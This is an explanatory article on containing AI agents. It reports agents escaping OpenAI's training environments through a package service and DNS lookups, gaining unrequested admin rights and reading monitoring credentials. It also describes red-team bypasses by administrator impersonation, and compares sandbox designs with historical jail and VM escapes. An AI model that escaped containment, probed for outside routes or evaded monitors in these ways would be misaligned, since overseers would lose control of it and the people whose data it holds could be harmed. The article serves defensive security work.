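OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in July 2026 through a package service that OpenAI had set up partly to keep them off it. Four designs published since then put the software that permits or refuses an agent's requests outside the agent's environment, in case the agent takes over all of it. Many agents already in use lack much simpler protection.

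### What deployed agents still lack

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested agents over six months, ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run around the clock. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the agents the team could exploit typically shared four faults: they answered unauthorized users, could run any code, had no limits on outgoing traffic, and could read passwords and keys in plain text.

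NVIDIA calls the first fault the most common. Several agents held one employee's credentials but took requests from any authorised user on the internal network. A colleague, or an attacker with a colleague's account, could misuse those credentials or collect them for later use. NVIDIA therefore ranks access control above the sandbox in its list of remedies.

Owners most often tried to prevent harm by telling the model to avoid risky actions, sometimes with a second model as a reviewer. The testers got past both by claiming to be administrators, leading the agent towards a secret through a series of harmless-looking requests, or asking for routine work with a harmful side effect. A reviewing model has particular trouble catching harmful side effects of routine work, because coding agents install packages all the time and a malicious package can run code as it installs.

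Strict limits on outgoing traffic slowed the testers down, since they had to do everything through the agent. But they still got secrets, because the agent could read them and repeated them in the chat. A network filter can't stop that without also blocking the agent's normal replies, so secrets have to stay out of the agent's environment. NVIDIA recommends its own product, OpenShell, as one possible sandbox, but these findings don't depend on it. The article doesn't report how many agents had each fault.

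### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

Suppose an attack has to get through three layers: a virtual machine, a network filter on the sandbox, and a second filter on the cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. Suppose also that each layer fails in 5% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 of attacks, or one in 8,000.

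If every sandbox can use a package service with its own internet connection, an attacker who takes over the service can bypass all three layers. If the service also fails in 5% of attacks, the chance that either the service or all three layers fail is 1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.000125), or about 5.01%.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| One layer | 5% |
| Three independent layers | 0.0125% |
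| Three layers and a shared service that bypasses them | 5.01% |
| Four layers and the same service | 5.0006% |
| Three layers and a service that fails half as often | 2.51% |
| Three layers and a service behind an independent layer of its own | 0.26% |

Adding a fourth layer makes almost no difference while the service still provides a way around it. Improving the service helps much more, and putting a separate barrier between the service and the internet helps most.

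These rates are invented, and real ones aren't fixed, because an agent can keep trying for hours. Real layers are also rarely independent. Two filters may run on the same kernel, accept the same administrator password, or contain the same engineer's mistake. But the calculation suggests a useful question for any design: what single failure would defeat several of its protections at once?

### Four places to put the checks

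The first of the four designs is the research environment that OpenAI rebuilt after the July incident. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes open-source software that runs each agent job in a Firecracker microVM and decides on the host whether to allow each outgoing connection. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM for people who run coding agents on a Mac. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) goes furthest by not trusting the host either.

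| Design | What has to stay trustworthy | What the design protects from an agent in full control of its own VM | What such an agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's environment | The cluster's firewalls and gateways | The network limits, which the agent can't change | Attack any service that its VM can reach |
| Tracekit Box | The host, the signer that approves and records actions, and the person who approves new sites | Real keys, unapproved sites, the record, and the user's copy of the project | Send the project's contents to an approved site |
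| SideKernel | The Mac, Apple's virtualisation software, and SideKernel's own program on the Mac | Files outside the shared folder, and the Claude login | Read, change or delete the shared folder, and send it out if the network is on |
| Airlock | The processor, its firmware, and a second VM that holds the supervisor | Real keys, file and network rules, and the log | Misuse an approved service |

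### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI first responded by requiring a microVM for every job in the affected system, blocking all outgoing traffic and removing Artifactory. Its longer-term design runs high-risk or untrusted code in virtual machines and limits network access independently at the sandbox and at the cluster.

When an agent in a high-risk job requests a web page, the sandbox lets it contact only a service that supplies cached web content, and only when the work requires it. The cluster's firewalls then apply their own rules to the same traffic. OpenAI can allow live fetching for other research jobs case by case. Other systems monitor approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

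An agent that takes over its virtual machine should still face the cluster's limits. In July, an agent got around a similar limit through Artifactory, so OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every service that the sandboxes can still reach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the aim is that taking over one job or one supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet.

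Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, quoted by The Stack, argues that the agents never needed a caching proxy, because people or other agents could have put the requested packages in a read-only location. He also says that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. His argument is convincing for a hacking test that doesn't need live web access, but this approach suits other work less well because an agent often discovers halfway through a job that it needs another package.

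The new protections failed on September 20. An internal research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post, and OpenAI's search tool didn't give it the answer. The model began testing other ways onto the internet and found what TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes as a gap in DNS filtering. It used DNS lookups to send questions to a public chatbot and receive the replies. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI stopped training again.

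The DNS server had become the shared service that bypasses the other layers. Detection worked better because there was more than one monitor. The one for unusual DNS traffic had excluded this environment, but another raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first reply, and someone was investigating three minutes later. The response then depended on an automatic shutdown, which failed. OpenAI staff were unsure whether the run had stopped and took two and a half hours to end it by hand.

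In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a further rebuild around offline environments, which the company tested by having its strongest models attack them. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet, which confirms that the virtual machine can't be the only layer. OpenAI has better evidence about its boundaries than there is for the other three designs, because its tests used capable agents that were trying to get out.

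These measures have mainly required time and computing power from OpenAI. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and in August it still had a significant number of jobs to move to the new environment. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

### One outgoing connection through Tracekit Box

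The microVM in Tracekit Box has no network card. Its only links to the outside are a few direct channels to the host, and Ghosh treats everything that arrives through them as hostile. When an agent tries to contact a website, this happens:

1. A small program in the microVM passes the request to a proxy on the host.
2. If the site is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its address and refuses any that belongs to a private network, the host or a cloud provider's internal services.
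3. The signer, a separate program that the agent can't reach, allows or refuses the connection and signs a record of the decision.
4. If the site isn't on the allowlist, a person on the host has two minutes to approve it. The proxy looks up the address only after that.
5. The proxy connects to the address it checked. Before it forwards any encrypted data, it confirms that the connection names the site the agent asked for.
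6. If the site has a secret bound to it, the proxy replaces a placeholder in the request with the real key.

The order in step 4 matters because a DNS lookup alone can carry data out, as it did at OpenAI in September. In this design, the agent can't make its own lookups, and an unapproved name never reaches a DNS server.

As with masked credentials in Claude Code, the real key stays outside the sandbox. The proxy inserts it only in requests to the exact sites the owner has named, and only in one part of the request. This would have blocked the kind of theft that NVIDIA's testers carried out through the chat, at least for keys the owner had restricted this way.

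Changes to the project come back as a patch, and the signer decides on each file before the software writes anything to the user's copy. Files that can start programs, such as editor tasks and automated build instructions, also need the user's explicit permission. This requirement covers several of the routes Pillar Security used to attack coding tools.

All 13 scripted checks on a real host passed. They took 28.5 seconds, including downloading and starting the system, but Ghosh didn't measure how much the proxy and signer slow down normal work. He also hasn't tested the system with a capable agent instructed to escape.

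By default, the proxy decrypts only connections to sites with a bound secret. For other encrypted connections, it checks the destination but not what the agent sends. Some approved sites also fetch content from other servers on request. Ghosh gives the example of a public service for packages in the Go programming language, through which an agent could pass project data to a server of its choice.

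The host is this design's single point of failure. The first version of Tracekit Box doesn't use the jailer, a companion program that comes with Firecracker and confines it on the host. In Ghosh's tests, Firecracker, the proxy and the signer ran under the same user account, so an agent that escaped through Firecracker could probably have reached the keys, the allowlist and the signer. Running the signer under its own account would separate the record from the rest, and a witness on another machine would make the record harder to rewrite.

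### SideKernel and the problem of getting people to use a sandbox

Prasakis began by surveying how people work. Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 were running them in a sandbox and 35 never had. Most of those 35 had never considered it. Current and former sandbox users complained most about setting everything up again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files. Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts and university groups, and a third worked in security, so he expects the real share of sandbox users to be lower.

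SideKernel makes the microVM feel like the user's own Mac by automatically sharing the current folder, carrying over Claude Code's settings, and letting the user paste images from the clipboard. Prasakis treats the agent as an attacker with full control inside the microVM and relies on the Mac outside it.

In SideKernel, Claude Code's requests to its model go to a small proxy on the Mac, which adds the user's login and forwards them to Anthropic. The login enters the microVM only when a user first signs in from inside it, and SideKernel then moves the login to the Mac's password store. Other requests go straight to the internet unless a kill switch is on, which blocks everything except Claude's API. A command inside the microVM can turn the switch on, but turning it off needs the user's approval.

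To close the route used in the Cowork leak, SideKernel's proxy would have to reject requests to Claude's API that carry someone else's key.

Prasakis accepts two other risks for convenience. An agent can destroy anything in the shared folder, and any network service it starts automatically becomes available on the Mac. The shared folder also leaves the problem Pillar found, where an editor on the Mac may run a file the agent has changed. Tracekit Box avoids this by working on a copy, but the user has to review and apply the changes.

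In 23 tests of useful features, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the three other products passed 12. Prasakis built SideKernel and ran the tests, which did not measure security or speed. SideKernel has had no formal security review, keeps no logs of what the agent does, and can't yet approve individual sites while blocking the rest.

SideKernel is still a large improvement over running an agent directly on a Mac, because a hijacked agent can't access files outside the shared folder. If the network is on, though, the agent can send out everything in that folder, which for many developers holds their most valuable files.

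### Airlock and a host that may already be compromised

Tracekit Box and SideKernel both run their checks on the host, so an agent that breaks the hypervisor may reach the checks too. GPT-5.6-Cyber showed that agents can find such breaks. Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft try to design checks that still work after the hypervisor is broken.

Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory and processor state the hardware protects even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. The agent runs in one, and the supervisor, which holds the rules and keys, runs in the other. Modified firmware lets the two exchange data through memory that the host can't read.

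The agent's virtual machine has no usable network connection of its own. When the agent tries to open one, a small process catches the call and passes it through shared memory to the supervisor, which checks the destination and type of request against the owner's rules. If the owner has turned on the audit log, a new encrypted connection waits until a ledger on another system has recorded it. The supervisor then opens the connection itself and replaces the agent's fake credentials with real ones in requests to approved sites.

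An agent that takes over its own kernel can stop the small process or forge its messages, but it still has to go through the supervisor to reach the network. It also has to go through the supervisor to access files, because the supervisor's machine holds the disk. An attacker who takes over the supervisor too gains the keys and can ignore the rules, but can't rewrite records already in the outside ledger. The attacker could hide at most the last few seconds of file access, lookups and unencrypted web requests.

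Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with and without Airlock:

| Measure | Without Airlock | With Airlock | With Airlock and the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
| Part spent on local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | – |

Local work took 33% longer, but whole tasks took only 7% longer, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The ledger added another 4%, mainly by delaying each new encrypted connection by about a quarter of a second. The slowdown would be greater for agents that move a lot of data, because throughput between the two virtual machines was 51% to 70% lower than between programs in a single one.

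These figures are approximate because the researchers used a development board that imitates the necessary Arm features in software. No commercial processor with those features was available. They measured speed and checked that the system worked, but reported no test in which an agent attacked it.

Airlock isn't designed to stop denial of service, physical attacks or misuse of a service that the owner has approved. An agent working with a compromised host could still pass some information through timing or shared hardware. The supervisor keeps the network rules, file rules and keys in one machine, so a flaw in how it handles the agent's requests could compromise all three. The main argument for the design is that this single point of failure is smaller than a whole host.

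### What the extra protection costs

Strict checks take away functions that agents use. Tracekit Box carries only web traffic, so an agent inside can't log in to another machine over SSH. The agent also can't use graphics processors. Tracekit Box can decrypt every approved connection for closer inspection, but programs that accept only a site's own certificate then stop working. SideKernel runs Linux, so an agent inside can't test a Mac application. In an offline research environment, an agent can't do any work that depends on current information from the web.

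Airlock's 7% slowdown matters little for most office and coding tasks. Waiting for human approval can be much more disruptive. If an agent in Tracekit Box needs an unlisted site at night, nobody will be there to approve it, and the connection will fail. During the day, frequent requests may lead people to approve them carelessly, as Anthropic found in Claude Code. Owners can reduce both problems by listing the sites a job needs in advance, although a longer list also gives a hijacked agent more sites to misuse.

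Every checking program adds code that may have flaws. Tracekit Box contains about 25,600 lines, not counting tests. Ghosh used automated tools to feed it malformed input, and found and fixed nine faults. One fault could have let the proxy send a real key to the wrong site while the signed record named the right one. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines, roughly three-quarters of them in the firmware or the supervisor's machine, where a flaw would matter most. The supervisor's machine also needs a complete Linux kernel.

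This extra code is worth having if it takes over a job from something less trustworthy. A proxy that holds a key is a target, but without it the key would sit in the agent's environment, where an attacker could take it without attacking a proxy. The case is weaker for a second filter that runs on the same host and under the same account as the first, because it adds new flaws and is barely independent of the first.

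Owners most easily underestimate the administrative work of keeping allowlists short, replacing keys, installing updates and answering alerts. Tracekit Box refuses connections to the host's own addresses, but on many cloud servers it can't detect the public address, so the operator has to enter it by hand. If the operator forgets, an agent may be able to reach services on the host through that address.

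Large companies can make this kind of mistake too, as OpenAI did when its DNS monitor excluded a training environment. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear through several small changes that seem unrelated to security. It is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its environments. Most companies can't afford that, but they can repeat simple tests of the blocked routes after each change.

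## How agent containment compares with jail and virtual machine escape

The old rule of keeping an agent's checks outside its environment comes from operating-system engineers, who arrived at it while confining programs and customers they didn't trust. Many of the flaws they dealt with resemble the ones agents exploited in 2026. Their work is less helpful when an agent does harm using access its owner gave it.

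### chroot and FreeBSD jails

chroot is a Unix function that changes which folder a program treats as the top of the file system, so that the program no longer sees files outside it. Klara Systems' *FreeBSD Jails* dates it to the Seventh Edition of Unix, released in 1979. Programmers later began using it for security, and servers that offered files to anonymous visitors came to depend on it.

Chroot was a poor barrier because it covered only files, so a confined program could still observe other programs and interfere with them. A program with administrator rights could also get out, because the kernel didn't fully enforce the new top folder. When Linux developers argued over whether to close one such escape route, Alan Cox replied in *Re: Chroot bug* (2007) that chroot came from debugging and testing, and that a fence with 10,000 open gates is no better with 9,999. The next day he added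 that chroot "is not and never has been a security tool".

FreeBSD's developers had already built something stronger, called a jail. *Jails*, a 2000 paper by Kamp and Watson, describes web-hosting companies that wanted to let customers administer their own sites without giving them control of the whole machine. Each jail had its own files and a single network address, and programs inside couldn't see those outside. The FreeBSD kernel checked for administrator rights in about 260 places, and only about 35 of those checks accepted a jailed administrator. New kernel code refused jailed administrators unless its programmer chose to allow them. No process could leave its jail or change the jail's settings.

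### VENOM and the runc flaw

In May 2015, Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed a flaw in the simulated floppy drive that many virtual machines used. He warned in *VENOM* (2015) that an attacker could use the flaw to escape from a virtual machine and reach the host and every other virtual machine on it.

The damage depended on how the host ran QEMU, the program that simulated the drive. According to Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015), the usual management software on Ubuntu ran QEMU under a separate user account and an access policy, so an attacker who took over QEMU could do much less. Ubuntu had 13 days' private notice and released its fix on the day the flaw became public.

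A 2019 flaw in runc, the program that starts containers, let a malicious container overwrite the host's copy of runc and so run code on the host as administrator (Sarai, 2019, *CVE-2019-5736*). The attack worked only when someone on the host started a container from the attacker's image or ran a command in a container the attacker had already altered. Docker and Kubernetes both relied on runc, and LXC, another container system, had a similar flaw.

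Correctly configured user namespaces blocked the attack because they prevent a container's administrator from having administrator rights outside it. The default policy of AppArmor, a Linux access-control system, didn't block it.

### What carries over to agents

Agent containment largely faces the same classes of flaw as jails and virtual machines. VENOM was a flaw in a simulated device that few people still needed in 2015, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found flaws in similar QEMU code 11 years later. The runc attack worked when runc, a program on the host, handled something the container controlled. Pillar Security's attacks on coding tools worked in much the same way, but through a code editor. Symbolic links that can lead an agent out of a shared folder resemble the older chroot escapes.

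Defenses against jail and virtual machine escape also apply to agents. Ubuntu's protections against VENOM are close to what QEMU's developers now recommend. FreeBSD denies a jailed administrator privileged operations by default, and the same approach would have suited Google's Antigravity, whose macOS policy allowed everything it didn't explicitly forbid.

A guest must not enforce its own limits, but current agents often do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares the model to an untrusted user, the program that runs it to a kernel, and its tools to system calls. In all four agents the researchers tested, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input. An attacker who took over the input code could therefore bypass the file checks. Claude Cowork's local version had a related weakness because the proxy that checked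 its account key ran inside the virtual machine it was meant to restrict.

Kamp and Watson acknowledged that jails were not meant to stop programs from communicating through interfaces the jail accepts, such as an ordinary network connection. A hosting company could accept this limit because its customers' websites were supposed to serve the public. But when an agent leaks private data, it often does so through an interface it is allowed to use.

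### Where an agent differs from a hosting customer

Marchand and colleagues point out that an agent can run code in its container by design, so an attacker doesn't have to break in first. Hosting customers in 2000 could already run code, even as administrator, but they had accounts and bills to pay. An agent may run code because of a sentence on a web page, and the agent's owner may never learn who wrote that sentence.

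Escape attempts also take less time and effort than they used to. When Sarai announced the runc fix, software suppliers got working attack code immediately and the public got it seven days later. That delay helps only if other people need more than a week to write their own attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote its first, imperfect attack on KVM in about an hour. In SandboxEscapeBench, most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages. Trail of Bits now recommends treating capable agents as an "advanced persistent threat", a term usually used for well-funded groups that work on one target for months.

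Escape attempts can crash the sandbox, which helps the defender detect them. When the newer models crashed their sandboxes in SandboxEscapeBench, they typically did so about 11% of the way through the attempt. An operator who investigates every crash, instead of automatically restarting the sandbox, would have a fair chance of noticing such an attack early.

An attacker who controls only the text an agent reads is in a weaker position than a hosting customer trying to escape a jail or virtual machine. The customer can run a program, read the error and try again. Someone who emails an agent has to get the model to follow their instructions, usually without seeing what it does, and most injections fail. But they need no account and may not need to escape at all, because the agent already has access to things they want.

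### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Hardy, describes how a program can misuse its access without anyone breaking into it. About 11 years earlier, many customers of the computing company Tymshare shared a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so engineers gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

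The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but it became unsafe when the engineers added the permission. The compiler then ran with both the customer's authority and its own, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for each file.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use a separate one for its statistics. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler's output there.

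In July 2026, OpenAI's package service acted as a confused deputy by using its own internet access to make requests for agents that had none. OpenAI says agents also got the service to store one of their container images under the name of a trusted one, but that it found no other job that ran the image. The Cowork leak fits the term less closely because the attacker supplied the key for the upload, though Claude could read the files only through access the user had given it.

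Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents. Some products already have something similar, such as the restricted login in Claude Code's web version.

Capabilities would work less well for an agent than for the compiler. The compiler's code always wrote statistics to the statistics file, so separate capabilities for its two jobs kept it from using one job's permission for the other. A language model decides how to use its capabilities each time, so a stranger's message may still get a mail assistant to put customer records in a reply, even if it has separate capabilities for reading records and sending replies. Narrow capabilities limit what the assistant can leak, but they can't stop it from combining them badly.

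### The cases side by side

The table sets the older flaws beside the recent agent cases.

| Case | Boundary | What failed | Was there an escape? | What would have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chroot | A restricted view of files | Enforcement against administrators | Yes, by several routes | A jail, or no administrator rights inside |
| VENOM, 2015 | Virtual machine | A simulated floppy drive | Possible | Tight limits on QEMU |
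| runc, 2019 | Container | The host program that starts containers | Possible | User namespaces |
| SandboxEscapeBench | Container | Planted bad settings and old flaws | Yes | Correct settings and updates |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber against QEMU | Virtual machine | KVM, QEMU and a network library | Yes | Fewer features, faster updates, tight limits on QEMU |
| PwnEscape | Firecracker microVM | The host kernel's network code | Yes | No network connection, if the agent can work without one |
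| Pillar's tests of coding tools | Mostly operating-system policies | Outside programs acted on what the agent wrote or requested | Yes, mostly without breaking the sandbox | Running those programs under the agent's limits |
| SharedRoot in Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | The guest's kernel, and a share that covered far too much of the Mac | Yes, to the user's files, though the hypervisor held | Sharing only the connected folders |
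| Claude Code's project settings | A question about trusting the folder | Settings took effect before the answer | No, the commands never ran in a sandbox | A container around the whole program |
| Claude Cowork file leak | Network allowlist | An approved address accepted uploads to any account | No | A check on the account |
| Anthropic's phishing exercise | None that kept the credentials from Claude | The user pasted in the attacker's prompt | No | Hidden credentials and a strict allowlist |
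| Vercel Sandbox certificate flaw | Network allowlist | An approved server contacted an unapproved one | Only data got out | Decrypting traffic at the firewall |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Containers and outbound controls | The package service | Yes, to the internet | A separate barrier between the service and the internet |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Workers that opened strangers' files | File handling, and credentials that were too powerful | Yes, to several clusters | A DMZ and narrow credentials |
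| Irregular's test environment | Network settings | A mistake left the internet open | No | Trying an outside connection beforehand |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Limits on internet access | DNS filtering | Yes, to a public chatbot | Blocking outside lookups |

Of the 13 recent cases, a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor was decisive in only four: SandboxEscapeBench, the QEMU test, PwnEscape and SharedRoot. In all four, people were deliberately testing the boundary. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on their virtual machines without anyone asking them to, but they still needed the package service to reach the internet.

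The table probably understates how common misuse of permitted access is compared with escapes, because its cases aren't a fair sample. Researchers look for escapes, and companies pay for them. Rashidi reports that the rules for coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, excluded manipulated model output that crossed no security boundary. Misuse of permitted access can also leave only authorised requests in the logs.

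### The containment guidelines of 2017

Nine years before these incidents, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, worked out how to confine an AI with at least human-level ability. They saw containment as a temporary way to test such a system safely while researchers developed better protections. They divided the problem into seven parts: the threat, the trade-off between security and convenience, the mechanisms, sensitive information, human error, tripwires, and staying secure when one part fails.

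Their advice on layers has held up best. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they checked had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, so they recommended combining different kinds of barrier and arranging them so that an attacker could reach an outer layer only after breaking all the inner ones. OpenAI's environment didn't meet that condition in July 2026, because agents could use the internet-connected package service without breaking out of their container. OpenAI concluded in its report that security controls have to be independent of one another.

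Babcock and colleagues also expected computer clusters to be the main technical difficulty, since existing sandboxes weren't built for programs spread over many machines. As a precaution, they suggested stopping an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. OpenAI's package service made a similar buildup of information possible, because it kept the agents' notes after each run. They also worried about the software that controls graphics processors, which is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware, but none of the cases in the table depended on it.

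The guidelines warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to raise false alarms. OpenAI's staff made a different mistake in June 2026, when they misjudged how much a real alarm mattered and let the test continue after the network scan. A rule that any scan of the company's own network stops the run would have removed the need for that judgement. Such a rule also requires a working shutdown, which OpenAI didn't have in September.

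The guidelines also recommended keeping tripwires where the AI couldn't disable or study them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets OpenAI's agents read in July included credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool.

Babcock and colleagues also correctly predicted that researchers would accept little more than "light containment", their term for virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, unless they believed their system was close to human ability. They thought stricter measures, such as limiting an AI to a few yes-or-no answers, would be inconvenient and leave a developer behind its competitors. Most users of agents still have only light containment, if any. The invoice reader in a DMZ is closer to the strict end, because it can pass on only a few fixed fields.

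The advice to keep security manuals and details of the AI's software away from it is now much harder to follow. It seemed possible when researchers expected to control everything the AI learned from. Today's models learn from huge collections of public text, and the agent that attacked QEMU downloaded the source code.

The guidelines were also written for a laboratory with a few carefully chosen staff, whom a clever AI might manipulate. They covered spies and disloyal employees, but not a stranger who gets the AI to follow instructions hidden in a document. The motives they described, mainly self-preservation and gaining resources, also don't fit the incidents of 2026 well, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to finish spreadsheets and pass tests. The barriers the guidelines recommended are still useful, because they don't depend on why an agent is trying to get past them.

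### Stronger isolation or finer permissions

Security specialists disagree about whether to put the most effort into stronger isolation, such as a microVM with few devices, or into closer control over each action the agent may take.

In 2000, Kamp and Watson argued for isolation over detailed permissions, which they said take so much work that administrators either give up and allow everything or wrongly believe they are safe. Permissions also overlap in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a backup program that is allowed to read every file can read the secrets used for logging in, so it can in effect become any user.

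Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 denylists (lists of forbidden commands) that developers had published on GitHub. Each kind of bypass worked against 69% to 98.6% of the lists. This is strong evidence against denylists, but weaker evidence against allowlists, which refuse any command not on the list.

Part of the case for permissions is that they add less overhead. Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that containers and microVMs suit agents on developers' machines poorly because they take longer to start and require people to manage system images. They propose a lightweight Linux sandbox that limits individual programs and needs no administrator rights. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, so the paper isn't a neutral comparison.

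Hardy makes the more important argument, that isolation can't stop a program from misusing access it is supposed to have. Rashidi describes the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks each tool call before it runs. A strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, assuming they couldn't compromise the checking software. Another system, PORTICO, withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the job that required it.

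Permissions can fail if the person who writes them is dishonest or makes mistakes, but Rashidi found that every enforcement method in the survey assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in the policy. In one study, agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases, and none of the access-control papers addressed this.

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) compared a microVM with a traffic filter using two attacks. The first sent the contents of the agent's environment, which can include keys, to an outside listener. The tester ran the command directly, assuming that a prompt injection would eventually succeed. The second attack exploited a Linux kernel flaw that had existed since 2017.

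| Protection | Data theft | Kernel attack |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | Succeeded | Failed |
| Permissions and traffic filter only | Failed | Altered a file that another container could see |
| Both | Failed | Failed |

The result was fairly predictable, since Red Hat chose one attack to suit each kind of protection. It didn't test a hypervisor flaw or theft through an approved server, and either might have got past both protections. But the kernel attack does expose a weakness in permissions enforced by software on a shared kernel. An attacker who can alter the kernel's copy of a file in memory might be able to alter the checking software too. This also applies to Sandlock, because it has no kernel of its own.

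Shared benchmarks rarely compare stronger isolation with finer permissions, so the incidents are the best evidence. SandboxEscapeBench, the QEMU test and PwnEscape support stronger isolation. The Cowork leak, the phishing exercise and the Hugging Face intrusion support finer permissions, because a better hypervisor would have changed little in any of them. SharedRoot supports both, because the attack relied on a weak guest kernel and a share that was far too broad.

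Whether to strengthen the sandbox or limit the agent's permissions first depends on what the agent can access. An agent that runs strangers' code but has no private data or passwords is most dangerous if it escapes, so its owner should strengthen the sandbox first. For an assistant that reads company mail and can send replies, most of the danger lies in ordinary use of the mailbox, and a stronger virtual machine would do little to reduce it. Coding agents on developers' own computers need both protections from the start because they run unfamiliar code next to the developer's passwords.
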